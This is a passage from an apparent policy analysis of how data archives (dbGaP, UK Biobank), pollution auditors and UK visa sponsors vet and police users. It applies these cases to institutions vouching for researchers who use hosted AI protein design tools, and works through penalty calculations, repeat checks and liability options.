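Approved users misused or mishandled data in 13 cases, or about one in every 3,250 approvals. This count excludes breaches of publication dates, which protect other scientists' priority rather than the participants. The rate per researcher must be higher, because one project can include requests for several datasets.

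In one of the 13, a researcher put controlled data on a website meant for sharing unrestricted data, and three people without approval downloaded it. He told NIH within 24 hours of realising. NIH confirmed that the three had destroyed their copies, and it suspended his access for six months. NIH records no action against his institution.

Another researcher did work that she had not described in her application and that the limits on the data did not allow, then included the results in a manuscript on a preprint server. NIH suspended her access for six months too, and required her to destroy the data and the analyses. It recommended that a senior official at her institution review her future applications. NIH does not say who noticed the violation, but anyone could have read the preprint.

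NIH suspended 11 of the 13 users, for between one and six months, but did not suspend any institution. After one researcher strayed from an approved project, NIH recommended training for the signing official, and the institution sent all its users a memo. Judging by this record, a signing official who approved every request without reading it would have had little reason to fear a penalty.

### Why the recorded number is too low

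Researchers and institutions agree to report a violation within 24 hours of identifying it. The researcher did so in three of the 13 cases. NIH's summary does not identify who discovered the other ten, and it does not mention a signing official finding any of them.

A reporting rule works only if someone notices the problem and is willing to report it. If a researcher approved to study asthma also uses the same data to study depression and publishes nothing, NIH is unlikely to find out, because the data is on her university's computers. Several of the recorded cases left public evidence, such as a preprint or a web page, and cases without it are much harder to count.

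The medical informatics association AMIA (2022) urged NIH to adopt a strong audit policy, with civil and criminal penalties. NIH has since tightened its computer security rules. It also extended the 24-hour reporting duty to software developers who work with the data, according to the university association COGR (2024). Between December 2025 and March 2026, NIH consulted on a new policy for controlled-access data, according to its *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). More reporting duties will not reveal much about researchers who do not report.

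UK Biobank's experience suggests how many more violations a search can find.

### UK Biobank's checks and its contract

UK Biobank does more of the vetting itself than NIH does. According to its Oversight Committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026), an institution must first show a record of legitimate health research and be in a country that is not under British, American or EU sanctions. Staff then check the background of each researcher, who must be affiliated with a recognised research organisation, and run every name through sanctions software. They also review whether the project is health research in the public interest. This is close to the direct checking that Carter and Butchello propose for design tools, except that the institution also makes a promise.

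Institutions sign a Material Transfer Agreement with UK Biobank, a non-negotiable contract that usually runs for three years. The institution promises to use the data only for the approved project, share it with nobody else and delete it at the end. Every year it must also confirm that everybody with access is registered and that it is complying with the contract. UK Biobank checks the resulting publications against the approved project, and their authors against the registered researchers.

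From 2012, approved researchers downloaded UK Biobank's data to their own computers. UK Biobank opened a cloud platform to them in 2021, and in 2024 it made the platform the only way to access the data, with a few exceptions. By then it had supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects.

### Volunteers' records in public code

Scientific journals often ask researchers to publish the code behind their results. Some researchers mistakenly uploaded UK Biobank volunteers' records along with their code. UK Biobank first detected this in 2022 and found more cases as more journals asked for code, its chief executive told volunteers in March (Collins, 2026). The records had no names, addresses or exact dates of birth.

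A *Guardian* investigation in March 2026 found that UK Biobank health data had been exposed online dozens of times. One dataset held hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* reports that UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices.

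If each notice concerned a different project, 80 notices would cover about 2 per cent of the 4,000 projects that received downloads, more than sixty times the rate of user violations at dbGaP. The comparison is very rough because some projects may have prompted several notices, dbGaP's figure counts requests rather than projects, and fewer journals asked for code before 2018. But UK Biobank also built software that searches public code every day, and an organisation that looks for leaked data will find more of it than one that relies on users to report it.

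UK Biobank suspended a major American university, which it has not named, because one researcher there was not taking enough care with the data. Everyone else at the university who used UK Biobank also lost access.

### Records for sale on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its data was on sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings to examine. Nearly all offered help with analysis, or statistics that anyone can download free, but three appeared to offer volunteers' records. Staff traced these records to the projects that had received them by matching coded identifiers and other details in the data.

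The first listing, which advertised records on all 500,000 volunteers, was traced to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had logged in with a colleague's credentials, exported the data and put it up for sale. Another listing was traced to Tongji Hospital, where the lead researcher gave a similar explanation, saying that a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account.

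The remaining listing is still unexplained. A screenshot in it showed identifiers from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset the hospital obtained from the seller had gone to a different project, at a hospital in Shanghai. UK Biobank nevertheless banned Chao-Yang and its partner, the China-Japan Union Hospital, and may revisit the decision when it finishes investigating.

Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. All three sets of records had apparently left through the cloud platform. Its software stopped users from downloading the original files but let them download their own results, and nobody checked whether those results files actually contained individual volunteers' records. The company that runs the platform looked for suspicious activity only after the event, and UK Biobank's own monitoring did not pick up the listings. An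 independent expert who reviewed the case thought that without the email UK Biobank might never have known.

Once UK Biobank asked, the hospitals could find out within days who had used an account. This is the local knowledge that Feldman and colleagues expect institutions to have. But UK Biobank could not verify what the hospitals told it. A lead researcher facing a ban has some reason to blame a junior person who was never on the project, whether or not the story is true.

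*Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, by the campaign group medConfidential, calls the investigation neither comprehensive nor forensic. The criticism has some merit, because three of the committee's five members were on UK Biobank's board and the committee acknowledges in its report that it relied heavily on accounts from the institutions under investigation. The report is still much more informative than anything NIH has published about a single case.

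### Who paid for the breach

UK Biobank banned four hospitals. At one of them, Second Xiangya, it is closing every approved project, including those of researchers who had nothing to do with the listing. The hospital belongs to Central South University, which has projects of its own, but UK Biobank has asked the university only for assurance that the hospital will meet its obligations. How much a ban hurts an institution therefore depends partly on whether a hospital and its university count as one institution or two.

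Researchers elsewhere were affected too. On 23 April, at the British government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform to everybody and emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them. Some replied about thesis deadlines and funded projects. UK Biobank had hoped to reopen in early May. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), it was still waiting for official approval in mid-November and planned closer checks on institutions as well as researchers. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites the university's users to a briefing on 16 December about a staged reopening.

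Before 2026, institutions faced few consequences for neglecting the contract. After their contracts expired, about 700 institutions did not confirm that they had deleted the data, even though UK Biobank had reminded them. Many may have deleted it and ignored the reminder. Still, each had signed a promise to delete the data, and UK Biobank had a contractual right to audit them. The Oversight Committee apologised that UK Biobank had been too slow to police how researchers used the data.

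The terms for reopening are stricter. Collins (2026) says in *UKB-RAP* that only institutions that have completed their training, annual reports and deletions will get access. This now gives institutions that want to keep working with the data a practical reason to find the old files.

### What the signatures achieved

Neither archive has reported a case in which an invented scientist got data because an institution had signed for them. This is mildly encouraging, but some impostors may have succeeded without anyone noticing, and others may have given up when they learned that an employer had to sign. In 2024, a group promoting racist pseudoscience was filmed claiming to have UK Biobank's data. UK Biobank replied that the group's statements were unreliable, and that one member had previously claimed to have the data while still trying to get it. If UK Biobank is right, its checks prevented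 him from getting the data.

GISAID, the database through which laboratories share genomes of influenza viruses and the coronavirus, uses a much lighter check. Users register by name with an institutional email address and accept the terms of use, but no official at the institution co-signs. The process is quick, which helps in an outbreak. But the address shows only that an institution gave someone an account, perhaps years ago, and the institution may not know that the person has registered.

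Even an institution that signs carefully vouches only for the person named on the form. According to their supervisors, the sellers at Second Xiangya and Tongji got access through other people's accounts, much as the salmon-vaccine designer did in the invented case of the fishing nets. Every institution that uses UK Biobank has to confirm each year that only registered people have access, but a compliance office can't tell from a list of names who is using each account.

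The signatures did little to stop misuse by genuine researchers. All 13 user violations at dbGaP involved approved researchers, and so did the leaks through published code. Most of these people were careless or impatient, and a grants officer could hardly have predicted which researchers would be. The Xianyu sellers apparently meant to profit, but they too worked or studied at real hospitals. As with the insider problem in laboratories, a background check reveals little about what somebody will do later.

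Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, similarly argues from the UK Biobank case that review before access has to continue as oversight afterwards, with institutions accountable for what happens to the data. The record supports this, particularly in how problems were discovered. A few dbGaP users reported themselves, UK Biobank's software searched public code, and an anonymous email revealed the Xianyu listings. I know of no case in either record where the official who signed for a user raised the alarm.

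### A copied file and a hosted tool

The host of a design tool would have some advantages over these archives. Once a researcher has downloaded a dataset, the archive can only ask her to delete it. After UK Biobank closed its platform in April, about 1,200 projects still held data they had downloaded earlier. If a model runs only on the host's computers, a user keeps no copy after the host closes the account.

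Users of a hosted design tool still keep their designs. UK Biobank's platform was also hosted, and users exported data from it disguised as results. A design tool's host would have the same trouble telling a harmless protein from a dangerous one, and checking by hand is expensive. UK Biobank estimated that it would need about 80 full-time staff to inspect what nearly 5,000 researchers a month take off its platform. Keeping a record of every design would cost less, and if a worrying sequence turned up at a DNA synthesis company, the host could search for the account that produced it. UK Biobank traced its data in much the same way, though a user could defeat a simple search by changing the sequence enough.

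The possible harms also differ greatly in size. UK Biobank knows of no case in which someone identified a volunteer from its data without the volunteer's help, and dbGaP could deal with most of its cases by having users destroy files. A design that helped someone make a more dangerous virus could kill many people, although that person would still need the skill and equipment to build it. dbGaP's rate of one known violation in 3,250 approvals cannot predict how often this would happen, because it mostly reflects scientists taking shortcuts, and people who want to cause an epidemic are far rarer. That rate is tolerable for an archive that can ask users to destroy its files, but it would do little to reassure the host of a model if a single misuse could be a catastrophe.

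## Whether testing, penalties and payment rules can correct a vetting party

Signing officials at dbGaP had little to lose by approving requests carelessly. Legal scholars have long asked what would make people in that position careful, though they have mostly considered accountants, underwriters and company lawyers. Checking a vetting party's work before anything goes wrong is more promising than punishing the party after a user it approved does harm, because punishment works badly if the harm is very rare.

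### Gatekeepers and their incentives

Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986), the standard account, defines a gatekeeper as a private party who can disrupt someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. For example, an accountant can stop a fraudulent share sale by refusing to certify false accounts. Gatekeeper liability holds the accountant legally responsible for failing to refuse. A university that vouches for users is in a similar position.

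Boatright (2007) lists three conditions that Kraakman set for imposing such a duty on gatekeepers. Threatening the wrongdoers directly must be ineffective, the market must give gatekeepers too little reason to act, and legal rules must be able to make gatekeepers deter wrongdoing reliably at low cost. The third condition is the hardest for vouching to meet. It probably meets the first two, since someone planning an epidemic is unlikely to worry about losing an account, and a university earns nothing by refusing its own staff.

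A careful gatekeeper may achieve little if a wrongdoer can go to another one. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, writes that success against deliberate misconduct depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can avoid the honest gatekeepers. A guest looking for a sponsor can ask several institutions, while an employee cannot quickly change universities, so for guests the most careless institution on a host's list matters more than the average one.

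Partnoy, in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), doubts that reputation keeps gatekeepers honest. Some scholars expect it to, since nobody pays for an untrustworthy accountant's signature. But a gatekeeper, like the company it certifies, can weigh a quick gain against a later loss of reputation, so it is odd to rely on the gatekeeper's reputation as a safeguard while distrusting the company's. Universities care a great deal about their reputations, but these rest mostly on research and teaching, and outsiders would not notice careless vouching until something went wrong.

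### What a penalty would have to be

A simple calculation shows why rare harms are difficult to deter. The numbers are invented for illustration:

- A careful check costs the university $200 in staff time.
- One applicant in 100,000 is malicious and will misuse the tool if admitted.
- A careful check catches 80 per cent of malicious applicants.
- Investigators trace half of all misuse back to the university that vouched for the user.

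If the university considers only its own costs, it will check carefully when this saves more than $200 in expected penalties. With a penalty F for each traced misuse, the expected saving per check is:

F × 0.00001 × 0.8 × 0.5 = F × 0.000004

The penalty must therefore exceed 200 ÷ 0.000004, or $50 million.

Now suppose that an auditor examines one file in ten and always notices a missing check. Skipping a check saves $200 but carries a one-in-ten chance of a penalty, so any penalty above $2,000 is enough to deter it. This is 25,000 times smaller than the other penalty because it applies to skipped checks, which happen every week in a careless office. The other penalty applies only after an event that the office will probably never see. A university that vouched for 200 people a year would meet a malicious applicant about once in 500 years.

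The check may still be well worth making. Each check prevents 0.000008 misuses on average, so its benefit to society exceeds its cost if a misuse would do more than $25 million of damage, and an epidemic would do far more. But a university could skip the checks for decades, saving money every year, and never learn that it had taken a serious risk.

$50 million may be too low. If only one in a hundred malicious applicants went on to cause harm, the figure would be $5 billion. Most institutions could not pay that, and raising a penalty beyond what they can pay adds no incentive. Kraakman makes the same point about employees and firms without the money to cover the damage they cause. The FCA faced this problem on a small scale when it dropped the punitive part of Sapien's fine to keep the broker solvent.

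A large penalty for traced misuse could also make tracing harder. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen has argued, according to Kraakman's 1998 review, that a firm may avoid monitoring its staff if what it finds can be used to hold the firm liable. Tracing can also depend on an institution's cooperation, as when UK Biobank needed the hospitals' help to learn who had used an account. A university facing a $50 million penalty might keep few records and tell investigators little. If investigators could then trace only a tenth of misuse instead of half, the penalty would have to rise to $250 million to keep the expected penalty the same. One solution is to penalise institutions for failing to monitor, whether or not harm follows.

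The calculation so far assumes that the university is careless but gains nothing from approving applicants. If it does gain, careful checks cost it more. Suppose they cause it to delay or lose one honest applicant in 50, and each of these is worth $10,000 to it in grants and papers. That adds $200 to the cost of every check and doubles both penalty thresholds, to $100 million for traced misuse and $4,000 for a missing check. Audits can therefore correct a moderate interest in approving applicants with a penalty that a university could pay.

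The arithmetic also leaves out people's non-financial reasons to be careful. A biosafety officer may read an application closely because she takes her job seriously, and a professor may not want to sign for someone he distrusts. If money were the only motive, few universities would be checking anything properly now. Penalties matter most where these motives are weak or a busy manager overrides them.

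The assumption about audits is more doubtful. An auditor can easily see that a form is missing, but cannot easily tell whether the person who filled it in thought about the answers. Suppose an official can produce a convincing file for $20 without doing the real work, and an auditor who reads it recognises the deception only one time in 20. The official now saves $180 with a one-in-200 chance of a penalty, so the penalty must exceed $36,000 to deter faking. A smaller penalty would mainly lead officials to produce better paperwork. Somebody has to repeat part of the check to test the official's judgement.

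### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested repeat checks together with new payment rules. Since 1996, many factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an annual pollution audit to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could lose the client.

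The audit system's rules already included safeguards. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit a factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

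The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and ran for two years, 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for a new arrangement with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the report contained.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
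4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the study, the same colleges also secretly repeated measurements at a sample of those factories, so the researchers could see how honest ordinary auditors were.

Auditors' reports under the old system were very unreliable. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories were within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the repeat measurements were above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

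The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new one. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used the reports. It imposed its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mainly for extreme violations.

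The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The results also cover only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

### What a vouching scheme could copy

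A commercial body that vouched for independent researchers could adopt nearly all of the Gujarat reforms. Like the Gujarat auditors, it would depend on fees from the people it judged. Hosts could instead collect the fees in a pool, assign each applicant to a vetting body at random and pay the same amount for a refusal as for an approval. The fee would have to cover the cost of reading an application. A vetting body that charged much less would deserve suspicion, as a cheap pollution audit does, because it might not be doing the work.

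Universities are harder to fit into this arrangement because a host that sent a protein designer to a randomly chosen university for vetting would lose the local knowledge that makes vouching attractive. For the riskiest models, the host could randomly assign a second reader from another institution, who would see the home university's file and question it. Paying universities from a pool would cover the staff time but would not remove their interest in the researcher's grants and papers.

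Repeat checks would transfer better. A reviewer could recheck a random tenth of approved applications by telephoning the supervisor, asking the funder whether the project exists and confirming that only the named person uses the account. If each repeat check cost $400, this would add $40 to the average cost of an application. The reviewer should act within weeks, as the colleges in Gujarat did, while people still remember the decision. Testing every three years, the minimum in the British Virgin Islands, would be too late for many files.

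A second technician in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same instrument, but a researcher's intentions cannot be measured that way. A repeat check can establish that the facts in the file are true and that somebody asked sensible questions. The host cannot learn from it how many malicious people passed the vetting, because the sample may contain none.

Planted applicants could fill part of this gap. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the person in charge secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. The GAO did much the same when it tested ethics boards with an invented researcher. An employer would quickly notice an invented employee, so a host would need subtler tests. With permission from the university's leadership, a real virologist could request access for a project that did not match her laboratory's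 work, or an actor could ask the university to sponsor him as a visiting scholar.

If one application in 500 were a test of this kind, an office would meet a bad applicant 200 times as often as in the original example. Care would still catch 80 per cent of them, so the penalty needed for approving one would fall to $125,000. Even a careful office would fail one test in five, so a host should judge it on several results. A failed test might lead first to more frequent repeat checks, then to a limit on new accounts.

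### Student visas in Britain

British universities already vouch for outsiders on a large scale, and they earn fees from the people they approve. An overseas student generally needs a licensed university or college to sponsor her visa. The sponsor must do what it can to ensure that she is a genuine student, and the Home Office (the interior ministry) then decides the visa application.

Every year, the Home Office assesses each sponsor on three rates. According to ICEF Monitor (2026), a trade publication on student recruitment, the stricter thresholds come from a government white paper of May 2025. The Home Office's *Student sponsor compliance* (2026) sets them out:

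| Measure | Before June 2026 | From June 2026 | From June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications refused | Under 10% | Under 5% | Under 5% |
| Students with visas who enrol | At least 90% | At least 95% | At least 95% |
| Enrolled students who complete the course | At least 85% | At least 85% | At least 90% |

Each sponsor now receives a red, amber or green rating based on its worst result. An amber sponsor cannot increase its number of sponsored students, and its chief executive normally has to attend meetings with officials. A sponsor that misses one threshold is rated red. It gets an action plan lasting at least a year, a cut of at least 10 per cent in the number of students it can sponsor, and a final warning that covers its next five assessments. If it misses a threshold again in that time, or misses two at once, the Home Office will normally revoke its licence and ban it for two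 years. Sponsors with fewer than 100 students in the relevant group can ask for a more individual assessment, because a few cases could make their rates much worse.

The UK Border Agency, which then ran the system, carried out the threat in August 2012, when it revoked London Metropolitan University's licence. Officials had sampled the university's files and reported that some students had no permission to be in the country, that evidence of students' English was often missing and that the university did not monitor attendance properly. The university disputed the findings. More than 2,000 overseas students faced having to find another sponsor or leave the country, until the High Court allowed those with valid visas to continue for the academic year. The university regained a licence in 2013.

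In a more recent case, the Bloomsbury Institute, a private London college with 820 students from outside the UK, lost its licence on 5 August 2026. Times Higher Education's *Bloomsbury Institute loses right to sponsor student visas* (2026) reports that it had failed even the older, looser thresholds. Times Higher Education's *Bloomsbury Institute suspended from recruiting overseas students* (2026) reports that seven universities were facing action plans when the Home Office suspended the college in June. The difference in treatment may simply reflect how badly each institution had performed, but it is also easier to close a route for 820 students than for 8,000.

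### How sponsors protect their scores

A sponsor can lower its refusal rate by choosing students more carefully, or by avoiding groups whose applications the Home Office often refuses. Suppose a university sponsors 1,000 applicants, and the Home Office refuses 40 of the 200 from one country and 16 of the 800 from elsewhere. The university's overall refusal rate is 5.6 per cent, which earns it a red rating. If it stops recruiting from that country, its rate falls to 2 per cent, which is safely green, but it also turns away 160 people who would have received visas.

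Universities have responded in roughly this way. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that at least nine had restricted recruitment from countries they considered high-risk, including Pakistan and Bangladesh. The thresholds may not have caused every restriction, since some universities may have had other concerns about applications from those countries.

A less drastic option is for a sponsor to withdraw its support before the Home Office decides on a visa, because the case then does not count as a refusal. This rewards a university for catching a bad application late, but also for abandoning a good one that looks likely to be refused. Sponsors may also suffer for things outside their control. Times Higher Education's *‘Chaos’ expected as new visa compliance rules now due in June* reports complaints that universities could be judged on an intake affected by severe visa delays and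 allegedly unusual numbers of refusals.

A host that scored universities on how often their users triggered alerts could cause similar problems. Research offices might stop vouching for visiting scholars, recent arrivals or people from particular countries. They might also discourage work on influenza because it raises more alerts than work on nylon. The host could reduce these incentives by scoring universities on the quality of a random sample of their checks. It could also count an alert against a university only if a reviewer found that the university had missed something it should have known about.

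The Home Office also makes its own decision on every visa applicant, and refusals are common enough to produce a meaningful rate within a year. Hosts would lack a comparable measure, because known misuse of a design tool is so rare that nearly every university would have a misuse rate of zero, however careless it was. A host therefore has to create its own evidence through repeat checks and planted applicants.

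### Cutting off a whole institution

Feldman and colleagues rely mainly on the threat that a careless university will lose access for all its staff. Suppose 200 people there use a hosted model, each gets $5,000 of value from it a year, and the ban lasts two years. The university would lose $2 million, which is 4 per cent of the $50 million needed in the first calculation. That loss would be too small if only traced misuse triggered the ban, but 1,000 times larger than necessary if one missing check did.

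A host may hesitate to punish 199 innocent people for one colleague's offence, and a university that expects this will discount the threat. If the host carries out the threat only one time in 20, the expected penalty falls from $2 million to $100,000. A host that needs users also suffers a loss when it removes a university, unlike the Home Office when it removes a sponsor. UK Biobank could ban hospitals more easily because its data has few substitutes and it does not depend on any one hospital.

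Smaller penalties would be more believable than immediate removal from the list. A host could first stop a university from adding users, then close its access to the riskiest model, and remove it only after repeated failures. The host could also protect researchers who have done nothing wrong by letting them keep their accounts if someone outside the university has confirmed their identity and project. Similarly, the Home Office may let a sponsor that has lost its licence teach existing students for six months or until the end of their academic year, whichever is longer.

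Shared exclusion lists increase the loss. If ten hosts with equally valuable models all removed the university, it would lose $20 million, which is still less than $50 million. A bigger penalty may also make the first host more reluctant to report anyone. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each host, but a shared list needs a shared appeals process, because a researcher cleared by one host would otherwise need the other nine to correct their records as well.

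Sharing test results may be more useful than sharing punishments. If five hosts each repeated a different 2 per cent of a university's checks and pooled the results, they would together audit 10 per cent of its checks, the rate at which a $2,000 penalty was sufficient. The university would also answer one set of questions about its procedures instead of five.

In the example's numbers, the remedies compare as follows:

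| Remedy | What triggers it | Penalty needed to justify a $200 check | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for misuse | A traced misuse | $50 million | Few institutions could pay |
| Loss of access at one host | A traced misuse | $50 million, against a loss of $2 million | Too small, and hosts may not impose it |
| Loss of access at ten hosts | A traced misuse | $50 million, against a loss of $20 million | Still too small, and errors spread |
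| Audit of one file in ten | A missing check | $2,000 | Good paperwork can hide poor judgement |
| Planted applicants, one in 500 | Approval of a test case | $125,000 | Careful offices sometimes fail too |

### Keeping the host responsible

Somebody has to make the host run these tests, because a host that wants more users has little reason to pay for evidence that it should refuse some of them. The law could either hold the host responsible for bad checks, as most banking rules would, or give it a safe harbour like the American one.

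Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, examines a similar choice in securities law. Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels had proposed that underwriters and other gatekeepers report suspicions about their clients to a regulator and receive immunity in return. Tuch supports the idea but finds the immunity hard to design. Broad immunity gives an underwriter less reason to keep investigating once it has filed a report, while narrow immunity just adds reporting to the work it already has to do.

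A safe harbour for hosts would raise the same difficulty. If a certificate from the university were enough to protect the host from liability, the host would collect certificates and could stop asking questions. A host that remained liable even with one would gain little from the university's work and might refuse to host risky tools.

Eckstein and Shapira argue in *Compliance Gatekeepers* that companies should get lenient treatment for relying on outside experts only if those experts face a real threat of liability, or at least transparency about their work. American universities currently face neither when they vouch for users. Copying the safe harbour now would release the host from liability while leaving the university with almost nothing to lose, so both could be careless without penalty.

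Partnoy would instead remove the gatekeeper's defence of having taken care. An underwriter would automatically pay an agreed share of any damages for securities fraud, perhaps 10 per cent. Firms would save the money they now spend on documenting their care for a court. The scheme suits securities fraud, which produces lawsuits every year, better than misuse of a design tool. A host that expected no claim for a century would have the same weak incentive as the university in the first calculation, and a small academic host could not pay 10 per cent of the cost of an epidemic.

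A duty to test avoids that problem. The host would have to repeat a set share of checks and act on the results. If it didn't, a funder or regulator could penalise it before anyone was harmed. Kraakman's review gives this some support. It reports that liability for failing to take reasonable care may suit non-profit bodies, which include many hosts and most universities, better than automatic liability for all harm. A host that had met the duty could have a limited defence if a university deceived it, similar to the British defence for firms that took all reasonable steps. The defence should not cover alerts that the host ignored on its own servers.

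The host and university would also need to tell each other what they notice. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, Tuch's article in the *Virginia Law Review*, points out that lawyers, bankers and accountants on the same deal depend on one another, and warns that this can leave gaps between them. Tuch would encourage them to share information, because each may see only something slightly odd. A host might notice a run of viral designs while the university knows that the researcher has just left her virology group. Together these facts justify a telephone call, though neither is alarming alone.

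These measures would all cost money. A host that received 3,000 applicants a year and repeated one in ten checks, at $400 each, would spend $120,000 a year. A company could add $40 to the price of each account, but a university laboratory running a free model would probably need the money from the funder that imposed the duty.
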